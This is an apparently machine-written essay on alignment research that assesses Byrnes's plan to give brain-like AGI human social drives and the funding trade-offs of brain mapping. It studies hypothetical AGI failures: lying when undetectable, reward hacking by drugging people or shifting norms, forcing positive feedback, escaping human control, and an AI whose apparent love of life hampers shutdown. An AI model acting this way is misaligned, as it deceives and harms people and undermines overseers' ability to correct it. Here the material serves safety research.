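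A developer would want to copy kinder people, which requires knowing what made them kind. *Endogenous alignment*, an essay that endorses Byrnes's approach, points out that parents can teach a one-year-old to say "please" and not to hit because children already have instincts that make this teaching work. Byrnes thinks genes explain much of the difference between adults because they set the strength of each drive. He plans to look for evidence in the literature on personality. A developer who didn't know which drive strengths make people kind would have to guess them.

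There is little evidence about how people behave with unlimited power. Yudkowsky wrote in 2018 that he would be more or less content to give "the keys to the universe" to the researchers Paul Christiano or Carl Shulman, expecting to get them back. When Byrnes showed people this remark, some found it obvious, while others thought absolute power would corrupt anyone. In his *Notes*, he mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee's government detained opponents without trial, and his power was limited because he had to win elections. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to obey them, whereas a superintelligence with robots might not.

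### Honesty without a risk of getting caught

Byrnes's main worry in December 2025 was that social instincts may fail in an agent that does not operate at human speed, has no human company and faces no balance of power. He uses his own honesty as an example. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least faintly plausible. A superintelligence could find lies that nobody would ever detect, and then shame would no longer restrain it.

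Byrnes also replies that he mainly wants to live up to his image of himself as an honest person. He concludes this because he dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet happily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he's right. Some people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash into approving of them.

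A simple rule shows how much pride has to achieve. An agent stays honest if:

chance of getting caught × shame + hurt pride > gain from lying

Suppose a lie would gain the agent 2 points, the shame of getting caught would take away 50, and it has no pride. If the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, the expected loss from shame is 5 points and the agent tells the truth. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is 0.05 points and it lies. Now suppose lying also hurts its pride, taking away 3 points whether or not anyone finds out. The agent then stays honest even when it can't get caught, unless a lie would gain it more than 3 points. These numbers are invented, but a superintelligence would have opportunities far more valuable than any that tempt a person, so human-like pride might not be enough to keep it honest.

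Pride might also fade. People who imagine a watcher have usually grown up with real ones, and Byrnes concedes that people start behaving badly or erratically when they lose social contact or gain unchecked power. An AGI's speed could make this worse. Byrnes imagines an AGI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, so that an hour's wait for a reply would be like four days, and a weekend would be like more than six months. He writes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that Approval Reward fires most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. Such moments with humans would make up a tiny part of the AGI's experience.

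Byrnes hopes that a developer could adjust whatever makes people need regular contact, though he doesn't know what that is. He now thinks some motives survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right kind of setup, which is a little more hopeful than his position in December 2025. He based this change on introspection and argument, so funders have no new experimental evidence for it.

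### Too much sympathy

A drive that never faded could be dangerous too. Byrnes expects that Sympathy Reward alone would produce an AGI that wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible and might strap them to tables on heroin drips. He thinks Approval Reward prevents this in humans because it leads people to take pride in respecting what others want. He therefore wants an AGI to have both, although he finds their combined effect hard to predict.

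He argues that a suitable balance should exist. If Sympathy Reward is extremely weak, it does nothing, and if it is extremely strong, it overwhelms everything else, so some setting in between should do useful work without taking over. He admits that nobody knows the setting. It may also change as the AGI becomes more powerful. Suppose that an AGI scores each plan like this:

score = sympathy strength × happiness produced + pride

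| Plan | Happiness produced | Pride |
|---|---|---|
| Help people on their own terms | 10 | 5 |
| Drug everyone with existing drugs | 1,000 | −50 |
| Drug everyone with a drug that the AGI invents | 1,000,000 | −50 |

With these invented numbers, the AGI prefers existing drugs to helping people only if its sympathy strength is above about 0.056. Once it can invent a better drug, that threshold falls to about 0.000055. An AGI with a sympathy strength of 0.01 would therefore behave well in every test before the invention and disastrously afterwards. Pride could prevent this if it grew in proportion to the harm, but Byrnes's theory doesn't specify how pride grows.

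An AGI that wanted both to follow social norms and to maximise pleasure might also reach the same end by gradually shifting the norms until people approved of the drugs. Alignment researchers call this kind of workaround the "nearest unblocked strategy". It is a problem for other plans too, and Carlsmith concedes that his case for motives that aren't human-like doesn't address it. Byrnes replies that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas an AGI with foresight would notice what it was doing and object. But it would object only if it valued the old norms enough to give up the extra pleasure.

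### Which drives a developer could leave out

Byrnes would leave spite out of an AGI. He thinks compassion and spite work in similar ways but suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus control them. If so, a developer could reduce spite to zero and even raise compassion above the human range. He thinks sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough for an AGI to stand up to bullies without spite.

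Byrnes theorises that people recognise feelings in others through their own, so an AGI designed never to feel spite might not recognise it in somebody who was about to hurt a colleague. He suggests that an AGI may need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training, unless developers find another way to teach it what spite is.

An AGI without spite could still be indifferent. Even with the friend-or-enemy value fixed at +1, a stranger's suffering produces no reward or penalty if arousal is zero or if the AGI doesn't register the stranger as a person. Humans often become indifferent in this way, by shutting out people whose pain is unpleasant to think about, and much human cruelty requires only this indifference.

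The opposite mistake would be to build an AGI that spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes says that the face detector in the human brainstem mostly responds to three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. A developer could use a much better image classifier, and could just as easily make an AGI find cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting. Byrnes would tune the AGI to care about people and let animals benefit indirectly, since most people want animals to do well when it requires no sacrifice. But treating farm animals kindly does require some sacrifice, so such an AGI might see no reason to end factory farming.

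Status-seeking is much harder to remove than spite. Byrnes traces status-seeking to Approval Reward, so a developer who removed that drive would also remove the pride that is supposed to keep the AGI honest.

Aggression looks easier, because Wei and colleagues describe fighting as the product of dedicated circuits, which a developer could leave out. Byrnes would also leave out lust, play, love and the drive to be feared, since he sees no use for them in alignment. But an AGI with no aggressive drive might still attack people who got in the way of its other goals. Leaving out the more pleasant drives also carries a risk. Byrnes acknowledges that if a single AGI ended up in charge, whatever its makers had left out might disappear from the future for good.

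### What the AGI would take pride in

Because the drive behind status-seeking has to stay, Byrnes tries to control what the AGI is proud of. He imagines a man called Bob who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might become one because his friends love wine and he wants them to admire him. Or he might love the taste of wine, come to admire people who know a lot about it, and end up proud to be one of them.

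Byrnes doubts that an AGI would become honest by seeking the approval of honest people. Suppose it wants the approval of a man called Hugh, who approves of its answers on 100 occasions. If it was honest on 90 of them and seemed honest on all 100, then seeming honest predicts Hugh's approval better than honesty does, so a good learner would learn to seem honest.

Byrnes therefore prefers to start from something the AGI enjoys for its own sake. He would give it an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. He thinks these, together with Approval Reward, could develop into a lasting pride in working out the truth and telling people about it. He explains his own personality this way, and admits that he likes the idea partly because it feels familiar. One reader suspected that people with this kind of pride unconsciously choose their topics by calculating what will bring them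 status. Byrnes answered that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it.

Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would read widely, work out how to protect the world from other AIs, and discuss the options with people instead of acting on its own. He intends the plan for an emergency in which one group already has a powerful and ruthless brain-like AGI, others are at most a year or two behind, and attempts to pause AI have failed. He prefers this AGI to one that would solve the problem by itself, which would almost certainly escape human control, and to an obedient assistant, which he expects would flatter its users.

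Yet Byrnes says he hates the plan and expects it to fail. The AGI might be wrong, people might ignore its advice, or it might be so persuasive that nobody catches its mistakes. He is also still unsure how the love of understanding turns into pride, and calls the missing step an "internal cross-talk thing". A funder would therefore be paying for a small improvement in the odds of a safe AGI.

### A maternal instinct

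At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct. He argued that a baby's control over its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He said he didn't know how to do this technically.

Maternal care is a better model for a powerful AI than the wish for approval, because a mother looks after a baby that can't punish her. Neuroscientists can also study parenting in mice. But mothers favour their own children over other people's, and they overrule a child for its own good, which most adults wouldn't want an AI to do to them. Some animals also abandon or kill their young when food is short.

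Byrnes doubts that AGI needs a separate drive for love. He thinks the engineering principles behind companionate love are much the same as those behind Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. If maternal love is similar, research on those two rewards would cover most of what Hinton's idea requires. Otherwise, it would make sense to add the parenting circuits to the list of drives to decode.

### Planting a goal directly

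Byrnes has long had a rival plan, "Controlled AGI", in which developers would decide what the AGI should want and try to install that desire without copying human drives. In the version he describes in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, the AGI first learns about the world. The developers then find the pattern of activity that stands for "human flourishing" and adjust the AGI so that it likes whatever activates the pattern.

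Byrnes argues that an AGI that wanted humans to flourish would not cheat by convincing itself that everyone was flourishing, because it would judge this idea by its current desires and reject it. Similarly, if a villain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loved the moon would not tape a paper circle to the ceiling and believe that it was the moon. A reader replied that people deceive themselves like this all the time. It is also hard to know what the AGI's pattern for "human flourishing" represents, because it might be "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'".

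The plan requires no knowledge of the hypothalamus, but the planted desire might not survive further learning. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) explains that as an AGI learns from reward, its desires fit the reward function more and more closely. If they fit too closely, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting, the AGI exploits the function's mistakes, for example by forcing people to give it positive feedback. If developers stop updating the desires early to avoid this, the result is under-sculpting, in which the desires stay the same while the AGI's concepts change, until "human flourishing" no longer refers to what the developers meant.

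During 2025, Byrnes realised that copying human drives and planting a goal are two points on the same spectrum, and that both have severe problems. He had repeatedly rejected one approach because it kept updating and the next because it stopped. He now leans towards continued updating, as happens in people, and hopes the AGI would use foresight to protect the values it cared about. By July 2026 he was much more pessimistic about the Controlled AGI plan than about human-like drives.

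He also used to associate kindness in an agent with pausing the updates, but now thinks that a pause mostly produces phobias and caution. He thinks kindness requires a reward that depends on the right thing, such as the agent's belief that other people are happy. That conclusion is useful to anyone who designs reward functions, whether or not they copy the brain.

### How much more neuroscience the plan needs

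Byrnes's *Notes* break the installation of social drives into parts, and only some of them depend on further brain research. The last column is a judgement based on his descriptions:

| Task | Method he favours | Need for more neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Detect people | Ordinary image and speech classifiers | Little |
| Find the AGI's concepts of human feelings | Inspect the AGI and label them | Moderate, because nobody has a full account of human emotions |
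| Make the AGI think about people's feelings | Copy the brain's attention mechanism | High, because he has no alternative and the mechanism is conjecture |
| Turn a love of understanding into pride in honesty | Copy the "cross-talk" | High, because he doesn't know how it works |
| Set the strength of each drive | Study differences in human personality | Low at first, because much of the data exists |

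In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes asks for connectomes and other experimental data to test his "armchair hypothesizing". He also thinks that a complete human connectome and an enormous amount of interpretation might yield the missing account of emotions. That connectome can't realistically be finished before the 2030s, so a funder who wants results sooner should favour work on the attention mechanism, the personality data and reward functions.

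Byrnes says it would be surprising if the best plan for alignment turned out to copy biology. He hopes to find a general principle of which human drives are one example. Others are looking for good motives without drawing on neuroscience. A reader of *Reward Function Design* pointed to the corrigibility transformation, a method meant to give an AI a useful goal while letting people shut it down. It assumes that the AI chooses actions only for their consequences and that it actually tries to maximise its reward.

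Another reader proposed making AIs so averse to risk that they would accept a small, certain payment over a gamble on taking control. Byrnes objected that this works only while people control what the AI can get, because an AI that could earn its own money would have no reason to care about their offer. His objection is good, but it applies only to AIs that can already act without supervision, so the method might still be useful before then.

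### Whether installed drives would be real motives

A more radical criticism is that copied drives would leave out what makes human motives trustworthy. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that installing the brain's cost functions is only half of what alignment needs. He thinks a tendency towards variety, or entropy, moves all living things, and that drives such as hunger merely channel it. One of his examples is empowerment, a quantity that some researchers use to give artificial agents a kind of curiosity:

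empowerment = variety of outcomes − variety that remains after the agent chooses an action

Suppose an agent chooses at random among four doors. If each leads to a different room, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about where the agent will end up, and knowing its choice removes all of it, so the result is 2 bits. If every door leads to the same room, the result is 0. It is also 0 if each door leads to a random room, because the choice then has no effect on where the agent ends up.

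Kiefer claims that ordinary computers can't have motives of their own, because their circuits suppress the random fluctuations that living cells use. A program could pursue a reward without caring about anything, and he expects a capable one to hack its reward. If he is right, compassion on today's chips would be an imitation that nobody should trust, and alignment would need a different kind of hardware.

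Kiefer's most useful point is that people can revise their habits, and he cites an experiment that lastingly altered an innate fear response. Human goodness may depend partly on this flexibility, which a fixed reward function would not capture. The rest of his argument is less convincing. People hack their own rewards with drugs, even though their brains are not digital. An agent that wants as many controllable outcomes as possible also has a reason to seek power. Kiefer acknowledges that, by his account, plankton are deeply aligned with humans, so a funder who wants safe AI would need much more than deep alignment.

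### What people would owe such an AI

An AI with human-like drives might be able to suffer. Byrnes expects any brain-like AGI to be conscious, whatever its drives, and even if its makers try to prevent this. Kiefer thinks digital AIs don't value anything and suspects, for similar reasons, that they aren't conscious either. No accepted test could show which of them is right.

If Byrnes is right, how developers install the drives matters morally. An AGI that learned to recognise human pain from its own would need something like pain, whereas one whose developers labelled its concepts might not. A strong wish for approval could make criticism hurt, and a drive for company could make a fast AGI lonely while it waits for the next message. Developers would also have to test many copies by exposing them to rejection and conflict, then delete the ones that failed. Leaving out every drive without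 a safety purpose, as Byrnes would, should reduce the harm.

An AI that seemed to love life could be a safety problem whether or not it felt anything, because many people would object to switching it off. Byrnes expects calls for AI rights to become more popular. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that nobody should create conscious AI until people understand what they are doing. For a single short-lived AGI, Byrnes worries less about its experience than about the effects of its decisions. If AGI replaced humanity, though, he might prefer successors with something like human social instincts. That preference is a poor reason to spend alignment money, which is meant to prevent the replacement.

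### Tests on today's reinforcement learners

Byrnes has no test protocols yet, but a small team could try simple versions of his worries now. It could build a simulated world in which agents need food, show how they feel and remember who has wronged them. The team would train some agents with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, then change one condition at a time:

| Change | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
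| Lower the chance that others notice a theft from 50 per cent to zero | The agent steals as often as one that only fears punishment |
| Make one agent much stronger than the rest | It stops helping agents that can no longer help or harm it |
| Give one agent 100 turns for every turn the others get | It becomes less kind between meetings |
| Fix the friend-or-enemy value at +1 | It no longer recognises anger, or ignores agents in need |
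| Add a button that makes others look happy | It presses the button instead of sharing food |
| Change what the other agents look like | It abandons them, or starts feeding statues |

The team would need two comparison groups, one with no social drives and one with a plain penalty for harming others. If the plain penalty worked just as well, the formula from the brain would have added nothing. The team should also run each test at several strengths of sympathy, because a strength that works in one world may fail when the agent gets a more powerful button.

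A clear failure in a small agent would be a useful early warning, but success would prove much less, because such an agent can't invent a drug or outwit its makers. It may also lack a self-image, and Byrnes's answer to the problem of power depends on the AI taking pride in its self-image. To address this, the team could start with an LLM, which already has some idea of what others might think of it, and add the social rewards in further training. Byrnes has said that he could explain either result of a typical psychology experiment, so a funder should ask him to write down his predictions before the tests begin.

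## Whether the research would speed up brain-like AI

A grant meant to make brain-like AGI safer could also speed up its development, because the same experiments may show how the brain learns as well as what motivates it. Byrnes opposes a large part of neuroscience because of this risk. He gives research on human social instincts five stars out of five, and research on the brain's learning algorithms minus five.

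### Which discovery comes first

These ratings rest on differential technological development, the idea that people should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. A funder who can't stop a dangerous invention may still be able to help develop a safeguard against it first.

Here the safeguard is an account of social drives that a developer could turn into a reward function, and the dangerous invention is the cortex's learning algorithm. If scientists work out the cortex first, Byrnes expects people to start experimenting with algorithms powerful enough for AGI. They may want the resulting AGI to be compassionate, but they won't know how to make it so. He therefore wants the drives to have as long a lead as possible:

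lead = year scientists understand the cortex − year they understand social drives

Suppose, using invented dates, that without a grant scientists would understand the cortex in 2038 and social drives in 2040. A grant that moved the cortex to 2037 and the drives to 2036 would mean scientists understood the drives a year before the cortex, instead of two years after. But everyone working on other kinds of AI safety would have one year less, a loss Byrnes considers very important. He also considered how a delay might affect geopolitics, computer security and the chance of AGI arriving by another route, but none of these changed his mind much.

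Byrnes thinks neuroscience is on course to understand the cortex before the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he considers the wrong order. By his account, nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They have written many thousands of papers on how reward changes the brain, and practically none that directly address how the brain calculates reward. They can study the first question without answering the second, because their experiments only require knowing that rats like cheese and dislike electric shocks. Byrnes also believes the cortex is easier to understand, since it repeats one design while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many different ones.

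Laboratories have decoded loneliness and mating in mice, so "practically none" understates the existing work. Byrnes is still right that the formula for reward is neglected, because their papers don't report how much reward a mouse gets from company.

### What a map reveals about each subsystem

In 2023, Byrnes concluded that faster progress in connectomics would make the arrival of AGI go better, because a wiring map should reveal much more about drives than about learning.

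He argued that a map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, like the trained parameters of a network, which give only indirect information about the algorithm that produced them. He also estimated that scientists had already published hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex, so more data would add little. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of special-purpose circuits, and researchers seldom trace one unless it matters for a well-studied disease, as the hunger circuits do for obesity. Cheap mapping would therefore help most there.

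Byrnes has read hundreds of papers that trace neural connections, but he isn't an expert on mapping techniques. He thinks the best anyone can hope for from this kind of forecast is to do better than chance.

The spider example shows why a learning rule is hard to read from wiring. Suppose a map shows a connection of strength 1/3 from the concept "basement" to the alarm assessor. At least two rules could have produced it:

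- Under the error-correcting rule, the active concepts share the credit for an alarm. The basement weight would settle near 1/3 if a third of trips to the basement were alarming and no other concept explained why.
- Under a simpler rule, each connection records how often there is an alarm while its own concept is active. The weight would settle near 1/3 if a spider appeared on a third of the trips.

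In the spiders-in-the-basement example, the error-correcting rule would have given "spider" a weight near 1 and "basement" a weight near 0. But a researcher who knows the weight of only one connection and has no record of the animal's life can't tell which rule set it.

Experience so far also supports Byrnes. Researchers had mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex before he wrote, yet in 2025 Marblestone told Patel that nobody knows what the cortex is trained to do. Researchers also don't know whether it uses something like backpropagation, the method used to train most artificial neural networks.

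However, a map would show more than learned connections. Even if the cortex starts out knowing nothing, the genome has to supply its learning machinery. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes discusses how long scientists will take to work out the principles of that machinery. Marblestone thinks a map would help, and told Patel it would add a huge number of constraints on theories of the brain. For example, it could show whether the prefrontal cortex connects to hearing areas the same way it connects to visual areas, which a map of one cubic millimetre of tissue can't. It might also help show whether each connection learns from nearby signals alone or needs an error signal from elsewhere.

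Marblestone, a leading advocate of brain mapping, told Patel that "we need to understand the cortex and how it embodies a learning algorithm". He hopes brain mapping will provide this knowledge, which Byrnes rates at minus five stars.

AI may also make the cortex easier to reverse-engineer than it was in 2023. A program could simulate thousands of possible learning rules and discard those that produce the wrong wiring. It would do better with data that combine wiring and activity. The MICrONS project has collected such data for a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, covering more than 500 million synapses and the activity of more than 70,000 neurons. A reader who told Byrnes about the dataset hoped for similar work on empathy in mice, but work on the cortex is further along.

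The same tools would speed up work on the hypothalamus, though perhaps by less. A program can draw on many examples of one design in the cortex, while a drive circuit may occur only once on each side of the brain. The molecular labels in E11 Bio's maps would help with both regions, since they show more of what each synapse does. Byrnes's premise is still reasonable, but a funder should rely on it less each year as AI gets better at this kind of analysis.

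### Drives that help a machine learn

Even a map that left out the cortex could help someone build more capable AI. Patel's interview with Marblestone includes the line "The brain's secret sauce is its reward functions, not its architecture." Patel asked how people learn so much from far less data than LLMs need, and Marblestone suspects the answer lies in the brain's many cost functions. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, he writes that these functions might train the cortex to learn exactly what an animal needs for its way of life.

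Patel pointed out that this would explain how the genome can produce an intelligent mind when it seems too small to describe one. The whole human genome is about 3 gigabytes, and only a small part of it concerns the brain, but a thousand short rules for reward would fit easily in that part. If Marblestone and Patel are right, a company that wanted to train AI on less data would have good reason to copy those rules.

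Byrnes thinks an AGI needs only a few drives, such as curiosity, to be capable. Marblestone told Patel that an LLM already trained on human text may need even fewer. On this view, most of the Steering Subsystem matters for alignment rather than capability, which is a reason to expect less overlap between the two.

These two positions are compatible only if the drives that speed up learning are mostly different from the ones that make people kind. This table gives a rough judgement, which nobody has tested:

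| Drive | Possible benefit for safety | Possible gain in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Direct concern for other people | Small |
| Need for company | A reason to stay in contact with people | Small to moderate |
| Approval | Pride in honesty and in following norms | Moderate, because the AI would learn from people it admires |
| Curiosity | A starting point for a love of truth | Large |
| Play | Unclear | Large, because the AI would practise skills without instructions |

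The drive for approval is the most awkward case because it could help with both capabilities and alignment. Marblestone told Patel that social drives lead people to learn from those who know more and to trade skills with friends. A machine with such a drive might learn faster because it would have a built-in guide to whom to copy. Byrnes needs the same drive to make an AGI proud of its honesty. He also wants to start from an innate delight in understanding, so he can't leave curiosity to capabilities researchers.

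The history of AI suggests that companies may not gain much from neuroscience. In *The promise of NeuroAI*, Murray cites the neuroscientist Sam Gershman, who argues that algorithms come more from engineering problems than from the brain. One of Murray's examples is the Kalman filter, which uses noisy measurements to estimate something that changes over time. An electrical engineer discovered it, aerospace engineers refined it, and neuroscientists adopted it later. Marblestone agreed with Patel that the best computational theories of the brain seem to have come largely from AI.

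There are exceptions. Marblestone thinks neuroscience was part of why DeepMind worked on temporal difference learning, in which a program learns from changes in how much reward it expects. He also described a friend who improved some of an image-recognition network's results by putting a model of the early visual cortex in front of it. These gains are modest, but neither came from a complete brain map or a decoded set of drives, so they may be a poor guide to what those could do.

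### The case against brain emulation

In 2026, a critic of whole brain emulation argued that research towards it is harmful unless it succeeds completely, and that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would be quite bad. The critic agrees that a faithful digital copy of a person would be very valuable, because it would start with human values and could improve itself enough to protect humanity from other AIs. But researchers would have to emulate parts of the brain first, and AI developers could use those parts without the rest.

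A project is likely to get stuck in that range because some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others. For example, researchers might reproduce the fast electrical signals between neurons but not the slower changes that let a person learn. The copy might behave like a human for 30 seconds but not for ten minutes, and the critic thinks it would be about as useful as a current LLM. If the researchers used machine learning to fill the gaps, the copy would become more capable but less human. The critic also doubts that a large project could keep its discoveries secret until it finished.

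If partial success does harm and complete success does good, the project is worthwhile only when:

chance of complete success > harm / (harm + benefit)

The chance has to exceed 1/11, or about 9 per cent, if the benefit is ten times the harm, and about 33 per cent if the benefit is only twice the harm. These ratios are invented, but the critic expects most projects to fall well short of complete success.

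Byrnes agrees with much of this. He expects that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AGI, and that somebody would do so before emulations arrived. He still wants complete human connectomes because they could allow emulations to arrive almost as soon as brain-like AGI. With strong secrecy and luck, the world might then have a few years with emulations but no other AGI. The critic's doubts about secrecy seem better founded, since brain mapping already involves many laboratories and several companies.

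The argument is weaker against research on drives. An incomplete formula for sympathy is of little use to someone who wants a more powerful AI, but it might still help a safety researcher. The critic makes a similar exception for connectomics that doesn't try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithms, citing Byrnes's 2023 argument. But the critic believes in this exception only "a little bit", because a method that could map a whole brain could also map a small piece of cortex.

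That concern applies directly to E11 Bio's barcodes. A funder might pay for them in order to trace the hypothalamus, but once the method was cheap, any laboratory could use it on the cortex. The critic thinks something similar happened in AI safety research, where researchers who openly discussed the ideas behind AGI helped others make AI more capable but did not learn how to align it.

The critic is not a neuroscientist and says these opinions are mostly recent. The critic also answers Gershman's point about history: neuroscience may have given AI little so far because it hasn't yet made much progress, though nobody can test this explanation until it has made more.

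### What others would do anyway

The harm a grant does depends on what would happen without it. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes Flourish as a company developing AI models inspired by the brain. About a fifth of the money came from Bezos, and the other investors include a venture fund owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Flourish says it wants AI that uses less power, since a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain. According to the critic of emulation, one of Flourish's neuroscientists has said that the company wants to collect brain data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

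So investors are already paying for the work that Byrnes rates at minus five stars. Flourish's $500 million is more than three times the cost of the five-brain mapping plan, and more than three times the roughly $150 million that the world spent on AGI safety in a year, according to a tally through 2024 that Byrnes cites. Google is also funding connectomics. Januszewski and Jain report that the fly map is complete and that research on fish and mice is under way.

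A simple model shows how much a grant might add:

years gained = years left × spillover × (grant / total spending)

"Spillover" is the share of a grant's results that helps people discover the brain's learning algorithm. Suppose brain-like AGI is ten years away and would take $1 billion of research to reach. A $5 million study of one drive circuit with a spillover of 10 per cent would bring AGI forward by 10 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.005 years, or about two days. The $150 million mapping plan with a spillover of 50 per cent would bring it forward by 10 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.75 years, or nine months. These numbers are invented, except for the plan's $150 million cost.

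The nine-month estimate assumes that each dollar buys the same amount of progress. It might be too low, because a cheap mapping method could also speed up everyone else's research. It might also be too high, because if Google or Flourish would soon have developed an equally good method, the plan would have brought AGI forward by very little. It is fairer to compare a grant with what is spent on brain-like designs than with the much larger sum companies spend on LLMs, since most of that money pays for a different approach.

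Other funders also reduce the benefit of paying for a map. If a company will map a mouse brain anyway, an alignment grant would only speed up the map or change what it covers. The grant would do more good where others have no reason to pay. A company looking for the brain's core algorithm will start with the cortex, and a medical funder will prefer circuits linked to disease. Byrnes says that, in his experience, trying to satisfy a funder with different goals damages safety research even more than he had been warned.

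Companies may also never produce the map. Marblestone told Patel that a start-up could promise to upload the brain and then fail to deliver even a mouse connectome. He had tried to interest AI laboratories in brain mapping seven or eight years earlier with little success, though he thought they might be more receptive now. Patel suggested asking them for 1% of their projected 2030 budgets in return for help with safety and an explanation of how AI works. A laboratory that accepted would expect to learn something it could use in its products, so a funder should check what a mapping project has promised its other backers.

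### Safeguards and open data

A funder can reduce the risk in several ways, but some of them conflict with how brain-mapping projects usually work. The judgements in this table are rough:

| Safeguard | Cost | What it would hold back | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map only the Steering Subsystem and its connections | Saves money, but loses some context | Most cortical wiring | Others can use the method on the cortex |
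| Study sympathy before curiosity or play | Almost nothing | Drives that speed up learning | Some drives do both |
| Publish cortical data later | Slower science and fewer willing funders | Cortical wiring, for a few years | Leaks, and no obvious date for release |
| Review results before release | Some expert time and a short delay | Unexpected findings about learning | Reviewers may miss something |

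Restricting the map is the most effective way to keep cortical data from spreading, because uncollected data can't leak. But a partial map would cut off the fibres that lead to thought assessors. As a compromise, a team could image the whole brain, trace only the neurons that connect to the Steering Subsystem, and delete the other cortical images. It then couldn't go back for anything it had missed.

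It is even easier to control which drives are studied, and a funder can do this when choosing between applications. Sympathy is a good drive to start with because it matters most for safety and adds little to an AI's ability. The drive for approval needs more care. A team that published a reward function for approval could test it on an ordinary public learning algorithm, to avoid releasing a better learning algorithm as well.

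Staged publication conflicts with the five-brain plan, which includes an online viewer for AI laboratories. Marblestone told Patel that focused research organisations help ensure that donors' money produces open science. Open data lets outside scientists find errors and alignment researchers search for circuits the team hadn't thought of. Public funders may also refuse to pay for data that others can't see.

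As a partial solution, the team could publish its maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem as soon as they were ready and hold back the cortex map until, for example, a reward function based on social drives had passed independent tests. This wouldn't hinder the developers the research is meant for, because they would need the reward formula, not the cortex map. But the tests might take many years, and if another group published its own map of the cortex in the meantime, the delay would have slowed other scientists for little benefit.

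Review before release is worthwhile for every kind of project, including theoretical work that needs no data. Byrnes already does a form of this by withholding some of his reasons for thinking LLMs won't be enough. Reviewers would need to understand both neuroscience and machine learning, and their income shouldn't depend on the project. They should also see the plans before the work starts, since ideas are much harder to keep secret once a whole team knows them. The grant agreement would have to let reviewers delay a release, because scientists with a finished paper have strong reasons to ignore advice.

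## Estimating the value of a grant and choosing what to fund

A $10 million grant would be large for research on drive circuits but small for AI safety as a whole. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose giving totaled about $570 million in 2025 and is expected to reach $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals overstate what goes to alignment. Some funders give to one another, so the same dollar can be counted twice, and the 2026 figure includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, plans to spend on catastrophic risks of every kind. But the list leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies.

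### Who works on drive circuits and who pays

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work. Arb Research, which reviews the technical field every year, treats the safety of brain-like AGI as a separate research agenda. Its 2025 data list one to five full-time staff for this agenda, with Byrnes the only person named and the Astera Institute the only funder. The reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda and used only public information, so they may have missed someone, but the agenda's share of technical staff is probably still below 1 per cent. Byrnes guesses that all technical alignment research unrelated to LLMs gets well under 1 per cent of the money.

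The count leaves out neuroscientists who study drives for other reasons, and they have far more money. NIH alone spent more than $10 billion a year on neuroscience in the early 2020s, mostly for medical purposes. Very little of that funds attempts to write a formula for social reward.

Astera has supported Byrnes since August 2022. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) committed over $1 billion to brain-inspired AGI over the coming decade. George came from Google DeepMind, and his group will study how an agent can keep learning, organise its memory and work out which of its actions earned a reward. These are questions about how to learn from reward. McCaleb wants the AGI to be aligned, but he doesn't list the choice of reward among the problems to solve. Astera is therefore putting far more money into the kind of research Byrnes rates at minus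 five stars than into Byrnes's work.

Astera's *AI Safety* defends this by arguing that some routes to advanced AI are probably safer than others, and that finding out how risky a brain-like approach is could shift the whole field. That is a fair reason to study such an approach on a small scale, but spending a billion dollars on it would also help build it.

The commitment affects the value of a new grant in three ways. It makes brain-like AGI somewhat more likely. It gives alignment researchers, for the first time, an identifiable team that will one day need a reward function. It also means Astera might fund a good project anyway, especially since *Sharpening Astera's focus* (McCaleb and Chou, 2026) names intelligence as one of Astera's two remaining areas and says Astera will use contracts and competitions as well as grants. A donor should ask Astera before paying for anything it might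 fund.

Drive circuits are mostly missing from other people's priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) summarises the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its executive summary puts misuse, open-weight models and AI that resists oversight at the top and doesn't mention neuroscience. Its section on specifying an AI's goals calls for more reliable ways to avoid reward hacking. That would cover the design of reward functions, but the section gives no special role to the brain. Schmidt Sciences' three AI safety funding calls in 2026 covered trustworthy AI, interpretability and multi-agent safety. The main exception is IFP, which included the five-brain mapping plan in its 2025 collection of ambitious projects, but Marblestone and Payne wrote that entry themselves.

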